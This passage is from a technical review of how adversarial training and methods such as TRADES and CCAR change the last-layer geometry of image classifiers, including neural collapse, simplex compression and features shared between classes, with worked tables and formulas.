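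To test the early classifier properly, an attacker would replace the loss with one that grows as the image's early activity moves away from the true class's average and towards another class's. PGD would work without further changes because the early layers have gradients like any others. Su and colleagues did not run such an attack, but Siddiqui and Breuel's late retraining comes close to it. They froze the early layers of a standard network, trained the late layers against attacks, and then ran a new attack on the whole hybrid. If the early layers supported a simple classifier that withstood such attacks 40% of the time, the late layers should have been able to learn something similar. They remained vulnerable, so a direct attack would probably push the 40% much lower.

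Nearest-centre classifiers applied to the early layers of an adversarially trained network did worse on that network's adversarial examples than those applied to the standard network did on the standard network's examples. Su and colleagues warn that the two figures are not directly comparable, because each network was tested on a different set of images. An attack on a robust network may have to alter coarser patterns, which would also disturb the early layers more.

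### Two simplices that coincide

Adversarial training changes where attacked training images end up at the last layer. Su and colleagues trained VGG11 and ResNet18 adversarially for 400 epochs, until the networks classified all their training images correctly with and without an attack. The class means of the clean images formed a simplex, as did those of the attacked images, and the angle between the two sets of means shrank towards zero. An attacked image of a cat stays in the direction of the cat class in these networks, whereas in a standard network it moves to the direction of another class. Attacked images still scatter more widely than clean ones.

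The angle between the two sets of means rose at first and then gradually dropped. Su and colleagues explain that a network at the start of training has no clear clusters for an attack to disrupt. As clusters form on clean images, attacks succeed more often and pull the two sets apart, until training brings them together again.

Su and colleagues also varied the strength of the training attack. They trained networks with limits of 2/255, 4/255, 6/255 and 8/255, then attacked all of them at 8/255. The higher the training limit, the closer the attacked images came to a simplex. The main results also held for CIFAR-100, for ImageNette and for attacks that limit the total length of the perturbation.

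Coinciding simplices are less informative about the cause of robustness than they may seem. Adversarial training trains the network on attacked images, and the features of training images usually collapse after long training. Once the network fits every attacked image with near-total confidence, the features of those images have little room to point away from their class's direction.

The attacked test images did not form a simplex, and collapse on test data was even weaker than after standard training. Accuracy under attack was below 40%, so the networks still misclassified most attacked test images, but Su and colleagues did not measure how well those images aligned with the weight vectors of their predicted classes. Siddiqui and Breuel infer from their plots that the remaining attacks on a robust network turn the natural activity of one class into that of another. If so, successful attacks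 on robust networks should give the closest alignment with ordinary members of the wrong class. This prediction is easy to test, and the result would matter for the feature view, according to which an attack on a robust network should add evidence that people can see.

### Robustness without collapse

TRADES, a training method from 2019, shows that the simplex is not necessary for robustness. Its loss has one part for accuracy and one for stability:

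L(x, y) + β × KL( p(x), p(x̄) )

The first term is the ordinary cross-entropy on the clean image. In the second, p(x) and p(x̄) are the probabilities the network gives for the clean image and an attacked version. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far apart they are and is zero when they are identical. The attack searches for the x̄ that maximizes this divergence, regardless of the label. Su and colleagues set β to 6.

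A two-class example shows how this differs from adversarial training, whose loss depends only on the attacked image.

| | Probability of the true class, clean | Probability of the true class, attacked | Adversarial training loss | TRADES loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confident network | 90% | 60% | 0.51 | 1.46 |
| Cautious network | 70% | 60% | 0.51 | 0.49 |

Adversarial training is indifferent between the two networks. TRADES strongly favours the cautious one, because an attack changes its answer less.

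Su and colleagues trained TRADES networks until both parts of the loss approached zero, long after collapse normally sets in, but collapse did not occur. The scatter within classes was about ten times as large as after adversarial training, for both clean and attacked images, and the class means did not approach a simplex. The result held for both architectures and all three datasets. Why TRADES prevents collapse is unclear. A preference for cautious answers cannot be the whole reason, since the network must have become confident for the loss on clean images to approach zero.

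The result counts against any version of the weights view that says robustness requires maximally separated weight vectors. It is consistent with the finding that imposing a simplex on the last layer gave only small gains once researchers used stronger attacks. TRADES networks could also help distinguish the weights view from the feature view, which angles in a collapsed network cannot do. If w_t and the mean of class t point in different directions in a TRADES network, its successful adversarial examples would show which of the two h aligns with.

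### A smaller simplex

Adversarial training can still produce a simplex, but Cao and colleagues (PNAS, 2025) found that the simplex shrinks, and that it shrinks more as the allowed perturbation grows. They observed this "simplex compression" in a wide range of models and datasets and developed a theory to explain it.

Shrinking does not change angles, so measuring angles alone would not detect it. If every class mean moves halfway towards the overall average, each remains 96.4 degrees from the others, and an attacked h that shrinks with them is exactly as well aligned as before.

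A robust φ might need a smaller simplex, because limiting how much φ stretches distances also limits the simplex's size. Suppose φ stretches distances by at most a factor L, and the two closest training images of different classes are 4 apart in pixel space. Their representations are then at most 4L apart. In a collapsed ten-class network, these representations are class means, and the distance between two means is 1.49 times the length of each, so that length is at most about 2.7L.

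| Largest stretch L | Greatest possible length of the class means | Distance from a mean to the boundary | Guaranteed safe distance in pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5.4 | 4.0 | 2.0 |
| 1 | 2.7 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 0.5 | 1.3 | 1.0 | 2.0 |

The safe distance is the distance to the boundary divided by L, as in the theorem of Khan and colleagues. It is the same in every row because it cannot exceed half the distance between the two images. A smaller simplex therefore doesn't make a network robust by itself, but we would expect one if adversarial training makes φ stretch its input less. A standard network may have long class means and a very large L, so that its margin is wide in h but almost zero in pixels.

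A smaller simplex also lowers the network's confidence, unless the weight vectors grow to compensate. In a collapsed ten-class network without biases, the true class's logit exceeds every other logit by 10/9 times the product of the lengths of h and w_y. A product of 9 gives the true class a probability of 99.96%, and a product of 2.7 gives it 69%. This may partly explain why robust networks often give the true class a probability of only 60% to 70% on test images they classify correctly.

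### Features shared between classes

Wei, Guo and Wang (2025), in *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training*, propose that adversarially trained networks rely heavily on features that several classes share. Wheels, for example, are evidence for both automobile and truck, so they rule out the other eight CIFAR-10 classes but do not help to tell these two apart.

To measure this sharing, they split each logit into its parts. Apart from the bias, the logit of class c is the sum of the entries of

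A_c = (h₁ w_c1, h₂ w_c2, …)

Each entry of A_c gives the contribution of one entry of h. Wei and colleagues averaged A_c over the attacked test images of class c, computed the cosine between these averages for every pair of classes, and added up the positive cosines. Ten classes give 90 ordered pairs, so the total is at most 90. The table gives this total for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, followed by accuracy under attack.

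| | Training limit 8/255 | Training limit 12/255 | Training limit 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sharing at epoch 10 | 16.7 | 15.6 | 14.4 |
| Sharing at the most robust epoch | 25.6 | 18.9 | 17.5 |
| Sharing at the last epoch | 9.0 | 8.7 | 8.4 |
| Accuracy at epoch 10 | 36.9% | 29.8% | 23.8% |
| Accuracy at the most robust epoch | 47.8% | 38.7% | 31.3% |
| Accuracy at the last epoch | 42.5% | 34.1% | 28.1% |

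At every limit, sharing and robustness peak together and then fall. The fall in robustness is an example of robust overfitting, in which a network keeps improving on attacked training images while it gets worse on attacked test images. Wei and colleagues found the same drop in sharing on CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, and in a small vision transformer.

Their explanation is that a feature shared between classes always leaves some loss because, for example, a wheel raises the logit of truck even when the picture shows an automobile. Early in training, this loss is small compared with the feature's benefit. Once the total loss is small, the network can reduce it further only by relying on features that belong to one class, such as the shape of a car's roof.

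They illustrate this with a linear model of three classes. Each class has one feature of its own, and each pair of classes shares one. A feature that is present averages μ, with a standard deviation of σ, and one that is absent is zero. The network gives weight w₁ to a class's own feature and w₂ to its shared ones, and an attacker can shift every feature by ε. The average lead of the true class over its closest rival is then

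w₁(μ − 2ε) + w₂(μ − σ/√π − 2ε)

The term σ/√π appears because the closest rival is the class for which the relevant shared feature is weaker, and the lower of two random values averages σ/√π below the mean. Training maximises this lead minus a penalty on large weights. It therefore sets w₂ to zero once ε exceeds (μ − σ/√π)/2, while w₁ stays positive until ε reaches μ/2.

With μ = 1 and σ = 0.5, the threshold is 0.36. At ε = 0.4, the trained network ignores shared features, and the correct class outscores any given wrong class under attack 65.5% of the time. Setting w₂ = w₁ would raise this to 71.4%, because two independent pieces of evidence are more reliable than one. The model discards a useful feature because its loss depends on the average size of the correct class's lead rather than the number of correct answers. Cross-entropy is somewhere between these two measures, since increasing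 an already large lead barely reduces it.

Softer labels, which give similar classes some of the probability, should preserve the features those classes share. Wei and colleagues tested this with knowledge distillation, where a network learns partly from another network's probabilities. With distillation, the classes' use of shared features barely fell between the most robust epoch and the last, and robust overfitting was milder.

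The table also gives a reason not to treat the total as a measure of robustness. With a limit of 8/255, the network has a much higher total at epoch 10 than at the last epoch but is less accurate under attack. Standard networks have much lower totals than robust ones, but Wei and colleagues measured the standard networks on clean images, and an attack may itself make the evidence for two classes more alike.

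A perfect simplex keeps every pair of classes equally far apart, so automobile can be no closer to truck than to frog. If networks approach the coinciding simplices by dropping shared features, they may become less robust on new images even as the geometry on training images becomes more regular. Consistent with this, Su and colleagues found that late in adversarial training, accuracy on attacked test images recovered somewhat while the angles between class means on the test set moved further from those of a simplex.

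The study only slightly supports the feature view of what causes adversarial examples. It shows that robustness is associated with particular kinds of evidence, but every entry of A_c is a product of h and a weight, so a change in the total could come from either.

### Families of classes in the pixel weights

Bai, Yan and colleagues (2021), in *Clustering Effect of (Linearized) Adversarial Robust Models*, had already found that robust networks group similar classes. They studied the weights from pixels to logits, which they obtained by removing a trained network's activation functions and batch normalisation and replacing max pooling with average pooling. The resulting network is linear, so it scores each CIFAR-10 class with its own vector of 3,072 weights.

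In adversarially trained networks, these vectors fell into two families, animals and vehicles. The cosine between two vectors was close to 1 within a family and close to −1 across families. Standard networks showed no such clear pattern. The class means in the ordinary, unstripped networks also lay closer together within each family.

Bai and colleagues offer only an intuitive reason why the stripped network's weights should reflect the original network, which is the one that classifies images. They therefore repeated the test on a model that was linear from the start, where the connection is exact. The adversarially trained version of that model again grouped its classes.

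| Linear model on CIFAR-10 | Clean images | Attacked images (PGD, 20 steps) |
|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 39.5% | 4.4% |
| Adversarial training | 29.2% | 20.8% |

Both explanations apply in this small case. Only the weights can change in a linear model, so they must account for the gain in robustness. But training replaced sensitive weights with ones that follow the division between animals and vehicles, which is a feature of the data. Clean accuracy fell by ten points, much as the feature view predicts for a classifier that gives up brittle but useful patterns.

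The families are hard to reconcile with a simplex, in which cat is as far from dog as from truck. Bai and colleagues' networks may have been further from collapse, since they were trained for 200 epochs and those of Su and colleagues for 400. The pixel weights could also show families even after collapse, because converting a simplex of weight vectors into pixels does not preserve its angles.

### Imposing a different geometry

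A more direct test of the last layer is to rearrange h and check whether the network becomes more robust. *Class-Conditional Activation Regularization (CCAR)* (Samanta, Singh and Chaudhuri, 2026) gives each class its own block of entries in h. For CIFAR-100 with 512 entries in h, each class gets five entries, and the remaining 12 belong to no class. For an image of class y, training adds a penalty proportional to the average of h_j² over all entries outside y's block. This pushes the classes toward perpendicular parts of the space instead of a simplex.

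They prove that if h and the weight vectors stay inside their blocks, no change to h shorter than

(w_y · h) / |w_y − w_k|, for the wrong class k that makes this smallest

can change the label. The limit applies to changes in h, not in pixels. The perpendicular arrangement is not even the best one for this purpose. For class means of length 1 and matching weight vectors, the limit is 0.707, compared with 0.711 for a simplex of a hundred classes.

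The penalty made the representation sparser. On CIFAR-100, 58% of the entries of h were zero for a typical image, compared with 11% in an ordinary network. The representation was also more robust to wrong training labels. With noise in 90% of the CIFAR-100 labels, a linear classifier on the frozen representations reached 74.2% accuracy, compared with 52.7% for ordinary training.

On a hundred-class subset of ImageNet, the network of Samanta and colleagues did better than an ordinary one against random noise and the one-step fast gradient sign method, but the two were about equally vulnerable to 20 steps of PGD. The PGD result is the better guide because a one-step attack can miss adversarial examples. Samanta and colleagues conclude that their geometry does not change the network's local curvature enough to stop a multi-step attack.

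This result is evidence against two explanations. If the weights view is right and the problem lies in the last layer, better separation in h should help against strong attacks, but here it did not. The penalty also reduces the overlap between classes, so harmful superposition, if there is any, must be among other features or in earlier layers. Huang and colleagues reported large gains from the opposite choice, a fixed simplex, but only against attacks that predate their defence.

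Both methods shape h and let φ adapt. Huang (2025), in *Geometric origin of adversarial vulnerability in deep learning*, instead trains the layers with local objectives, so that the representations within each class become compact and the classes separate inside the network as well as at its end. Huang reports that this makes networks more robust. Retraining such a network block by block, as Siddiqui and Breuel did, would show whether its robustness also comes from the early layers.
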